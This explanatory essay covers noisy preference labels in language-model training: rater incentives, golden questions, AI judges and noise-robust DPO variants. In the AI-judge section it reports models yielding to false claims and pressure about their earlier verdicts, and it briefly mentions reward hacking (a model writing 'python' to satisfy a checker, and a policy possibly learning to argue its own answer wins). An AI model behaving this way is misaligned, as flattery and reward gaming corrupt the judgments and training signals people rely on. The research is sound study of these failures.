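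Collecting labels in batches was also a way to manage raters. In 2019, new labels had been added to training while the model was still changing, so a poor rater's work could affect the model before anyone noticed. One night a coding error reversed the reward. The raters had been told to mark down sexually explicit text and may have done exactly that, but while the researchers slept, the model learned to write nothing else. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving any rater the power to stop a training run.

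Careful labels did not prevent over-optimisation. When Stiennon and colleagues trained policies hard against an early reward model, people's opinion of the summaries rose and then fell, until higher reward scores went with worse summaries. Nor did careful labels prevent a reward model from favouring length more than people did. The researchers had raters edit summaries to improve them, then asked other people to choose between the original and edited versions. When the edit shortened a summary, people chose the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

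### Removing the weakest raters

Stiennon and colleagues tried removing suspect labels after collecting them, and report that this generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that raters gave with low confidence were less useful than the others but still worth keeping. Leaving out raters who agreed less often with the researchers did not help.

The arithmetic of random error suggests why. By the rule given earlier, n labels with a flip rate of η carry evidence in proportion to n(1 − 2η)². Write d for the factor 1 − 2η among the good raters and d′ for the same factor among the weak ones. If a developer pools n good labels with m weak ones and treats them all alike, the evidence is proportional to

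(nd + md′)² / (n + m)

When m is small, this exceeds nd², the evidence from the good labels alone, if d′ is more than half of d. When m is larger, the weak raters can be slightly less accurate and still help. For example, if the good raters are right 75% of the time, a small batch of extra labels helps if their raters are right more than 62.5% of the time.

In the 2020 project, raters agreed with the researchers 73% of the time on average, and the least proficient raters agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons. If agreement is a good measure of accuracy, the cut-off for keeping a rater would have been about 61.5%, so even these raters should have been kept. A rater who clicks at random has a factor of zero and only dilutes the data, while one who follows a misleading shortcut does more harm, because their factor is negative on the pairs where the shortcut misleads. Filtering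 should therefore help mainly when it removes these two kinds of rater, and a team that has already trained and screened its raters may have few of them left.

Asking several people about the same pair improved the labels more clearly. The majority choice of three raters matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, up from 72% for one rater. To see what that implies, suppose that every pair has a right answer and that everyone makes mistakes independently. The published agreement rates would then mean that a rater is right about 82% of the time and a majority of three about 92%, and such a majority would match the researchers 78% of the time. The observed figure is almost the same, so the raters' mistakes were apparently mostly their own. (Mistakes that raters and researchers had in common would not show up in this comparison.)

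Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless usually bought one label per pair, to cover more pairs. They found that doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. They didn't compare three labels per pair with one label on three times as many pairs, which is the comparison a developer with a fixed budget would most like to see.

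### Paying for care that nobody can see

Close supervision took the researchers a great deal of time and the raters thousands of hours. Developers running large projects would rather use pay to make raters careful, but they face a problem economists call moral hazard. Reading two long answers properly takes time and concentration, and the developer sees only which answer the rater clicks. If pay depends on the number of clicks, the quickest rater earns the most. Hourly pay removes that reason to hurry but does not by itself reward concentration.

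The developer can't simply grade raters' labels as right or wrong, because most pairs of answers have no answer key and a careful rater may sincerely prefer the answer that most people reject. The developer also can't judge a rater by the finished model, because training mixes that rater's labels with many thousands of others.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats rater inattention as a problem of measurement first and pay second. In its mathematical model, a rater judges a share *a* of the pairs carefully and clicks at random on the rest, so the lapse rate is 1 − *a*. The developer wants to estimate *a*.

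The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. The chance that the rater and the expert agree is

½ + ½ · c · a

where c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. If 95% of careful raters and 95% of experts would choose the same answer, c is 0.81, and a fully careful rater agrees with the expert about 90% of the time. If the shares are 60%, c is only 0.04, and a fully careful rater agrees 52% of the time, barely more often than somebody tossing a coin.

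Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many of a rater's labels an expert would need to inspect to judge that rater reliably. They used four preference datasets, with recorded preference rates or reward model predictions in place of the true preferences. On three of the datasets, even an ideal expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, as in the paper's example, the developer might as well pay the expert to do the labelling.

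Their alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice, so that an unusual opinion no longer counts against a careful rater. The chance of a match becomes

½ + ½ · (1 − δ) · a

where δ/2 is the chance that a rater who is paying full attention contradicts their earlier choice. Suppose δ is 0.1, so that careful raters contradict themselves 5% of the time, and the developer pays a bonus to anyone who matches on at least 91 of 100 repeated pairs.

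| Share of pairs judged carefully | Expected matches in 100 | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95 | 97% |
| 95% | 92.75 | 81% |
| 90% | 90.5 | 52% |
| 80% | 86 | 9% |
| 50% | 72.5 | Almost 0% |

If the bonus is $20, a rater who goes from judging 90% of pairs carefully to judging all of them carefully gains about $9 on average. A rater who goes from 50% to 60% gains almost nothing, because they are still very unlikely to earn the bonus.

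More checking may not solve the problem, because a rater who knows the rules can adapt to them. With 1,000 repeated pairs and a bonus threshold of 910, a rater whose attention slips from 100% to 95% still gets the bonus about 98% of the time. The slip costs the rater less than 40 cents, compared with about $3.20 when there were only 100 repeats. Precise measurement lets raters aim just above the threshold. The developer can raise it, but then even diligent raters will sometimes miss it through bad luck, and those who dislike risk will want higher pay in return.

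This loss is the gap between the developer's payoff and what it would be if the developer could see effort directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues proved how quickly it shrinks as the number of checks, n, grows. With a single bonus, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n). With pay that rises steadily with the match rate, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other scheme can shrink it at a faster rate. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would cut the loss to about a fourteenth with the bonus and to a hundredth with steadily rising pay. Steadily rising pay works better because each additional careful judgment earns the rater the same amount, however many they have already made.

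These theorems assume a rater who knows the odds, dislikes risk and chooses how much effort to make accordingly. The comparison between repeated pairs and expert checks used real preference data, but the researchers assumed values for δ, the rate at which careful people contradict themselves, instead of measuring it. They also used the same δ for close and clear pairs, although careful raters may contradict themselves fairly often when their preferences are weak.

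### What the checks can catch

Developers also hide questions with known answers, often called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, extended the theory of bonuses to a wider range of tests. They argue that a good golden question has an answer that careful people agree on and looks like the other questions. They select as candidates the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then filter the list. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

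They tested this on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Some hidden questions were ordinary-looking pairs with a clear answer. Others were standard survey attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. People who got all the hidden questions right were also more accurate on the remaining pairs than those who didn't. The gap was wider when the hidden questions were ordinary-looking pairs, presumably because obvious attention checks catch only people who aren't reading at all.

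Golden questions can help a developer pick out careful raters. The researchers suggest that these questions also influence how raters behave, but those who pass could differ from those who fail even without that influence. Showing that bonuses make raters more careful would require an experiment that randomly assigns similar raters to different pay schemes.

The 2019 summarisation project shows the limits of golden questions. Scale AI mixed in comparisons on which several trusted raters had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. These comparisons contained only summaries by the original model, so they became recognisable as training changed the model's style. The filter also relied on the trusted raters' idea of a good summary, which may have differed from the researchers'.

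Neither kind of check is much use against shortcuts, as the table shows for four sorts of rater.

| Rater | Repeated pairs | Questions with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Always picks the longer answer | Passes | Fails only if the shorter answer is sometimes right |
| Reads carefully but has unusual tastes | Usually passes | Passes if the answers are clear-cut |
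| Asks a chatbot which answer is better | Usually passes | Usually passes |

The second row is a serious problem for any scheme that pays for consistency. A hurried rater who switches from clicking at random to always picking the longer answer will match their own earlier choices 100% of the time instead of 50%, and earn the bonus without reading anything. The bonus would then replace random error with shared error. The mathematical model doesn't include this effect because every careless click in it is random.

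A reward model that selects golden questions can introduce a similar bias. If it favours long answers, the pairs it is most certain about may mostly be ones where the longer answer wins, so a rater who just picks the longer answer will pass. Experts can remove questions whose answer key is wrong, but to correct this bias they would also have to add questions where the better answer is short, plain or less agreeable.

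Changing the task so that the shortcut saves less time may be more effective. Stiennon and colleagues had raters write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post, and say this exposed ambiguities that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Ziegler and colleagues propose asking raters for a fault or a correction instead of a preference. Two people who disagree about which fault in an answer is worst can usually still agree that both faults are real. In the ibuprofen example, the rater would look for a fault in each answer and so might notice the missing kidney warning. Neither team measured how much such a change alone improved the trained model.

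### AI judges

Many developers now have a language model compare the answers. An AI judge doesn't get tired, rush or click at random. At temperature zero, it should also give nearly the same verdict whenever it sees the same prompt, so it would easily pass a test with repeated pairs.

The experiment in which raters failed to notice a swapped choice had a second part with AI judges. Wu gave 15 models from eight companies 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and asked each model to choose the better answer and explain why. A second message calmly congratulated the model on preferring the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Wu counted how often the models went along with the false claim.

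Nine of the 15 models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false claims. In the one it missed, it first called answer A "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised A as focused and clear after the message said it had chosen A.

The models had an advantage over the human participants because their earlier choice and reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first give only a choice, without reasons, acceptance of false claims rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one. The most striking rise was DeepSeek-R1's, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly every false claim either way. Wu infers that some models only match the claim against their earlier wording, while others go back to the answers themselves.

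Explicit pressure had a much greater effect. The message correctly named the model's choice but said, without giving reasons, that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model switched in 91.4% of trials. That figure covers only 13 models because, for the other two, a coding error had mixed the pressure with a false claim.

Wu also reports that models accepted false claims more readily when they had chosen the answer that the human rater rejected. He called these preferences weak, but people often disagree with the labels in this dataset, so a model could hold a strong and reasonable preference against the label. The result therefore doesn't show that models gave way more often when they were unsure.

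As in the human experiment, these percentages are not error rates for labels, because they describe what happened after the first verdict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and several are small, so current judges may do better. Still, training could exploit the weakness found in this test. The answers a judge compares are also text, so a policy rewarded for winning could learn to insist that its answer is the better one. Wu did not test this, but it would resemble the earlier case in which a model learned to write "python" because the checker rewarded the word.

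An AI judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. Several of the models described earlier strongly favoured options in one position when they chose between tasks, and a model with the same bias would carry it into judging. The effect on the labels depends on how the developer orders the answers. Suppose that on 10% of pairs a judge picks the first answer regardless of its content. If the order is random, half of those picks are wrong, which adds a 5% flip rate that behaves like ordinary random error. If the newer model's answer always comes first, all of those picks favour the newer model, and the reward model will learn to favour whatever is distinctive about the newer model's style. Showing every pair in both orders exposes the bias but requires twice as many judgements.

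Circular preferences are harder to remove. The circular choices described earlier did not involve chatbot answers, but if a judge compared chatbot answers in the same way, no set of scores could fit its labels. Asking the judge again would produce the same circle, because the contradiction comes from its preferences rather than inattention.

The greatest difference between one AI judge and a crowd of people is that the crowd's biases can largely cancel out. Suppose that people differ in how much they like long answers. On pairs of equal quality, a typical rater leans 10 percentage points towards the longer or the shorter answer, but the leanings average out to zero across the population. For 100 raters, the average lean is typically about one point, so the longer answer gets around 51% or 49% of the labels. A single AI judge with a typical lean towards length picks the longer answer 60% of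 the time, however many labels it produces. If the two answers start out equally probable and β is 0.1, the ideal policy gives the longer one 60% of the time when the crowd favours it by 51%, and 98% of the time when the judge favours it by 60%.

Real crowds are less balanced than this, because many people favor length, confidence and agreement, and an AI judge trained on their labels may have learned the same preferences. Using several judges helps only as far as their biases differ. Most of Wu's 13 models gave way to pressure in about 90% of trials or more, although they came from several companies, so a panel of them would have had much the same weakness as a single model.

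## Training methods that discount unreliable labels

A developer who can't collect better labels can still decide how much to trust each existing one. This is easiest when several raters have judged the same pairs, because how often a rater agrees with the others is evidence of how careful that rater is.

Suppose one rater prefers answer A and two prefer answer B. A majority vote would pick B. But suppose the first rater is right 90% of the time and the other two only 60%, all three make their mistakes independently, and nothing else favours either answer. If A is better, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability that A is better is therefore

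0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%

The good rater outvotes the two weak ones. It would take six weak raters, all choosing B, to tip the balance the other way.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Developers rarely know how accurate their raters are. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy from overlapping labels alone. Their procedure starts with a provisional answer to every pair, such as the majority vote, and scores each rater by how often they match it. It then recalculates the probability of each answer, as in the example above, giving more weight to raters with higher scores. It uses the new probabilities to rescore the raters, and repeats the two steps until the scores and probabilities stop changing. Each round fits the labels at least as well as the last, but the procedure can settle on a solution that isn't the best.

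*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) builds this procedure into a training method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). The raters could also call a tie, so RGPO estimates a small table for each rater instead of a single accuracy score. The table can show, for example, that a rater often calls a tie when one answer is clearly better.

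RGPO uses the estimates to replace the majority vote with the most probable answer as the training label, and it drops pairs that are most probably ties. It also uses the estimates to weight each remaining pair in the DPO loss, with higher weights when reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild, because even an evenly split pair keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one.

The two steps can also conflict. In the example above, RGPO would choose A with 80% confidence but give the pair nearly the lowest possible weight. This is because the weight depends on a simple sum of reliability scores, and 0.9 against 0.6 + 0.6 is close to an even split.

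Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers for helpfulness. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs and 227 raters, and the part of HelpSteer2 they used has 11,824 pairs. They trained two models with DPO and two of its variants, SimPO and IPO, once on labels from simple voting and once with RGPO. The table shows win rates, adjusted for answer length, against an older GPT-4 model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of test questions with an AI judge.

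| Method | Llama-3-8B, MultiPref | Qwen2.5-7B, MultiPref | Llama-3-8B, HelpSteer2 | Qwen2.5-7B, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 30.3% | 49.1% | 30.3% | 49.1% |
| DPO, without and with RGPO | 35.6%, 38.3% | 50.8%, 52.0% | 28.8%, 31.8% | 44.3%, 46.4% |
| SimPO, without and with RGPO | 60.5%, 63.3% | 73.1%, 80.1% | 28.6%, 40.3% | 31.0%, 38.5% |
| IPO, without and with RGPO | 42.0%, 42.9% | 54.6%, 55.8% | 38.7%, 38.8% | 47.6%, 48.2% |

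With two further measures included, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores, 15 of them statistically significantly. Ten of those 15 involved SimPO, which had performed badly on HelpSteer2. SimPO cut Llama's unadjusted win rate there from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back only to 25.6%. With DPO, the gains in the table are smaller, at 1 to 3 points.

Most of the DPO gain for Llama on MultiPref came from the new labels, which alone raised the win rate from 35.6% to 37.5%. The weights alone raised it to 35.8%. The new labels may have helped partly by leaving out doubtful pairs, since RGPO classed 29% of pairs as ties and simple voting classed 12%. But removing the pairs on which raters had reported the least confidence raised the win rate only to 36.1%, so leaving out doubtful pairs probably doesn't fully explain the gain.

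It is less clear whether RGPO identified careless people. HelpSteer2 doesn't include rater identities, so Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater. In MultiPref, most of the raters with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few pairs, which made their scores unstable.

Developers often buy only one label per pair, which leaves no overlap to learn from. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get around this by using the policy as the second opinion. If the policy currently gives a recorded label probability p, and the rater's estimated accuracy is a, the probability that the label is right is

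w = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p)(1 − a))

Suppose the policy gives a label a 20% chance of being right. Then w is 69% if the label came from a rater with 90% accuracy, but 27% if it came from a rater with 60% accuracy. Training moves the policy's probability for the recorded label towards w, so the more accurate rater's label changes the policy more. The average w over a rater's labels becomes the new estimate of that rater's accuracy.

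On AlpacaEval 2, this method improved win rates by up to 7.0 points over standard training. Cao and colleagues also proved that it recovers the raters' true accuracies, but the proof assumes that the policy's probabilities already match people's true preferences. In practice, the policy learns those preferences partly from the same raters whose accuracy it is used to estimate.

### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

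If a dataset doesn't record who gave each label, the developer can assume that every label has the same chance ε of being wrong. Let ℓ be the ordinary DPO loss on the recorded label and ℓ′ the loss on the opposite label. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, mixes the two:

(1 − ε) · ℓ + ε · ℓ′

With ε = 0.1, training stops strengthening the policy's preference for the labelled answer once that preference reaches 90%. This limits the damage from any single label, but it doesn't correct for the flips. In the earlier case, 90% of raters prefer A, but a 10% flip rate leaves 82% of labels naming it. The conservative loss then has a target of 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18, or about 76%, which is further from the true 90% than plain DPO's target of 82%.

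Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε) · ℓ − ε · ℓ′] / (1 − 2ε)

To see why they divide by 1 − 2ε, let c be the loss on the correct label and d the loss on the wrong one. With probability 1 − ε the recorded label is correct, and the top line is (1 − ε)c − εd. With probability ε it is wrong, and the top line is (1 − ε)d − εc. In the average of the two, the terms in d cancel, which leaves

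(1 − ε)²c − ε²c = (1 − 2ε)c

Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives c, the loss that clean labels would have produced. In the example, robust DPO's target is (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9, the original 90%.

The correction works only on average, and it becomes more extreme as ε approaches one half. The table, based on formulas from Chowdhury and colleagues, shows how strongly a single label pushes the policy towards the labelled answer.

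| Policy's current probability for the label | Plain DPO | Conservative, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.1 | Robust, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.08 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 2.50 |
| 95% | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 2.05 |

Robust DPO adds ε / (1 − 2ε) to the push from every label, where ε is the flip rate. The addition is 2 when ε is 0.4 and 24.5 when it is 0.49. Wrong labels get this extra push too, so the developer needs enough labels for the wrong ones to cancel out. Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same increase in labels as the flip-rate formula given earlier, so a flip rate of 49% requires 2,500 times as many labels as a flip rate of zero.

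Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 clear-cut pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped. A separate model scored the reviews for positive sentiment. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.99 with robust DPO, the same as plain DPO trained on clean labels. The researchers knew the right value of ε because they had flipped the labels themselves.

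They also reported how much the scores varied between reviews, a measure of consistency that is rarely reported. After plain DPO on flipped labels, the standard deviation was 0.32, about what it would be if one review in eight failed completely and the rest succeeded. After robust DPO it was close to zero. So in this small model, random flips made the output erratic, and the correction removed the problem. But each review continued a different opening, so the test doesn't show how much the output would vary if someone repeated the same prompt.

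Nobody knows ε for real labels, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried four values on HH-RLHF and found 0.1 worked best. With that value, robust DPO improved Llama-2-7B's win rate by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

Another team found that the correction can also hurt performance. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on two models and three datasets. With 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO beat plain DPO in all six combinations, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. With no added flips, it did worse than plain DPO in all six, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. (One of the plain DPO results came from an earlier publication.) Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO in half the combinations even with 40% of labels flipped.

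### Discounting labels that contradict the policy

Plain DPO pushes hardest on labels that contradict the policy, and if the policy is mostly right, many of those labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues, who trained GPT-2-large on flipped labels in an experiment described earlier, proposed a remedy called distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO). If p is the probability that the policy gives to each recorded label, the loss is

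−β′ · log(average of p^(1/β′))

With the default setting, β′ = 1, each label's push is multiplied by p and divided by the average p. Labels that the policy gives a 5% or 95% chance then get equally small pushes, and labels in the middle get the largest. A smaller β′ discounts unlikely labels more heavily. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the policy gives two labels probabilities of about 90% and 37%. Their weights are about 1.4 and 0.6 with β′ = 1, and about 2 and almost 0 with β′ = 0.1.

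The name is slightly misleading, because distributionally robust optimisation normally trains a model to do well on the worst plausible version of the data, while this formula favours the version that the policy already fits best. The developer doesn't have to supply a flip rate, but has to rely on the policy's fit to indicate which labels are reliable.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF with up to 40% of labels flipped. In the table, accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the policy favours the answer the rater chose. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the one the rater chose.

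| Method | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 63.63% | 61.28% | 55.23% | 54.36% | 49.00% |
| Conservative DPO | 63.48% | 61.48% | 55.31% | 51.46% | 45.68% |
| Robust DPO | 64.37% | 62.53% | 57.11% | 52.15% | 53.54% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22% | 64.19% | 58.83% | 56.67% | 61.65% |

Dr. DPO had the best accuracy at every flip rate. Its lead over plain DPO was 2.6 points with no labels flipped and 3.6 points with 40% flipped, so most of the lead was there without the added flips. Wu and colleagues suggest that this reflects errors already in the dataset. The win rates are harder to believe, because Dr. DPO apparently did better with 40% of its labels flipped than with none. Corrupting the labels shouldn't improve a model, so something else probably affected the win rates.

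Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, also reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the policy, and it goes further by discarding the 20% of labels with the highest loss between rounds of training. About 60% of the discarded labels were ones the researchers had flipped, compared with 34% when they used the plain DPO loss.

That difference can decide whether filtering is worthwhile. Suppose 20 of every 100 labels are wrong. By the earlier rule, the 100 labels are worth about 36 clean ones. If a developer discards 20 labels and 12 of them (60%) are wrong, the remaining 80 are worth about 51 clean ones. If only 34% of the discarded labels are wrong, the remaining 80 are worth about 36, the same as without filtering.

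When Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a dialogue dataset with 40% of labels flipped, its win rate was 87.7% with ROPO and 82.7% with plain DPO. The modified loss alone raised the win rate by 3.7 points and filtering added another 1.7, which suggests that the loss mattered more in this case, although Liang and colleagues call filtering the most effective part of the method.

Gao and colleagues tested a filter that removes close pairs instead of labels that contradict the policy, so it helped only when errors were concentrated on close pairs. In that case, keeping only pairs whose winner had at least an 80% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula worked well, but a 99% threshold left too little data and made the model worse. Stronger regularisation did not help in the same experiments, probably because it limits what the policy learns from correct labels as much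 as what it learns from wrong ones.

### When errors follow the content

Apart from the filter for close pairs, these corrections mostly assume that raters' errors don't depend on the content of the answers. That assumption is false whenever raters share a shortcut, such as choosing the longer or more confident answer.

Suppose five people label every pair. Three always choose the longer answer, which is better half the time, and the other two read carefully and are right 90% of the time. The majority always picks the longer answer, so Dawid and Skene's procedure starts by giving those three raters perfect scores. The careful raters match the longer answer only half the time, so they score 50%, the same as someone clicking at random. Raters with that score have no influence, so the next round changes nothing and the procedure stops with the careful raters scored below the other three.

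Even if three careful raters outnumbered two hurried ones, the method could still favor the hurried pair. The statistical model fits the labels better if it treats those two as perfect, because they never disagree with each other. A procedure that starts from the majority vote should still end up rating the careful three as more reliable, but only because it stops at a solution that fits the labels less well.

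A developer can test for this problem by measuring how often raters agree with each other. The two careful raters in the first example agree on 82% of the pairs (0.9² + 0.1²). If they were clicking at random, they would agree on only half, so the errors are not independent. But the developer can't tell from the labels which group is right without outside evidence, such as an expert's fact-check.

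A rater's reliability can also vary by topic. Suppose a nurse is right on 95% of questions about medicines, which make up a tenth of the dataset, and on 60% of everything else. Her overall accuracy is 63.5%. If two raters who are right 75% of the time on every topic disagree with her about ibuprofen, her answer has a 68% chance of being right. A method that uses only her overall accuracy would put that chance at 16% and favor the other raters' answer.

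A single flip rate also fails when raters share a shortcut. In the earlier example, careful raters choose the accurate answer 70% of the time, and 30% of all labels come from hurried raters who choose the longer one. On average, these labels match a flip rate of 15%, so the table shows robust DPO's targets with ε = 0.15.

| | Share of labels for the accurate answer | Robust DPO's target | Careful raters |
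|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried raters click at random | 64% | 70% | 70% |
| They choose the longer answer, which is accurate | 79% | 91% | 70% |
| They choose the longer answer, which is wrong | 49% | 48.6% | 70% |

The correction works perfectly when raters click at random. When they use the shortcut, it makes both results worse, because it moves every majority further from an even split, including majorities for the wrong answer. Letting ε differ between pairs would help only if the developer knew which pairs mislead people.

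Methods that rely on the policy's judgment can directly discount the labels of careful raters. In the last row of the table, every label for the accurate answer came from a careful rater. If the policy has learned to favour long answers, these labels will have some of the highest losses, and a filter like ROPO's will discard them early. If the policy gives the longer answer a 90% chance, Dr. DPO gives a label for the shorter answer a ninth of the weight of a label for the longer one. If the careful raters choose the longer answer only half the time, the method from Cao and colleagues may estimate the raters' accuracy at 50% and give their labels no influence.

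People with unusual but sincere views face the same risk, since a low agreement score doesn't distinguish a minority opinion from a mistake. Partly for this reason, Liang and colleagues keep some of the plain DPO loss in their formula. The rest of the formula pushes the model to give all the probability to the majority's choice, even when the majority is narrow. They also worry that filtering could remove important questions, such as one meant to teach a model not to discriminate between occupations. ROPO therefore generates new answers to the discarded questions, but it always labels a new answer as worse than an original one. This keeps the question in the dataset but doesn't restore the rater's judgment about which original answer was better.

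*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a method that trains the policy to match a reward model's scores instead of the labels. A more cautious method considers a family of plausible reward models and maximises the policy's improvement under the least favourable one. The paper reports that these methods performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. However, the published version, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, acknowledges that a developer still needs a reliable way to extract a reward model from noisy labels. The cautious method also chooses its family partly by how well each reward model fits those labels. If most of the labels came from the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer, the reward models that fit best may all favour long answers.
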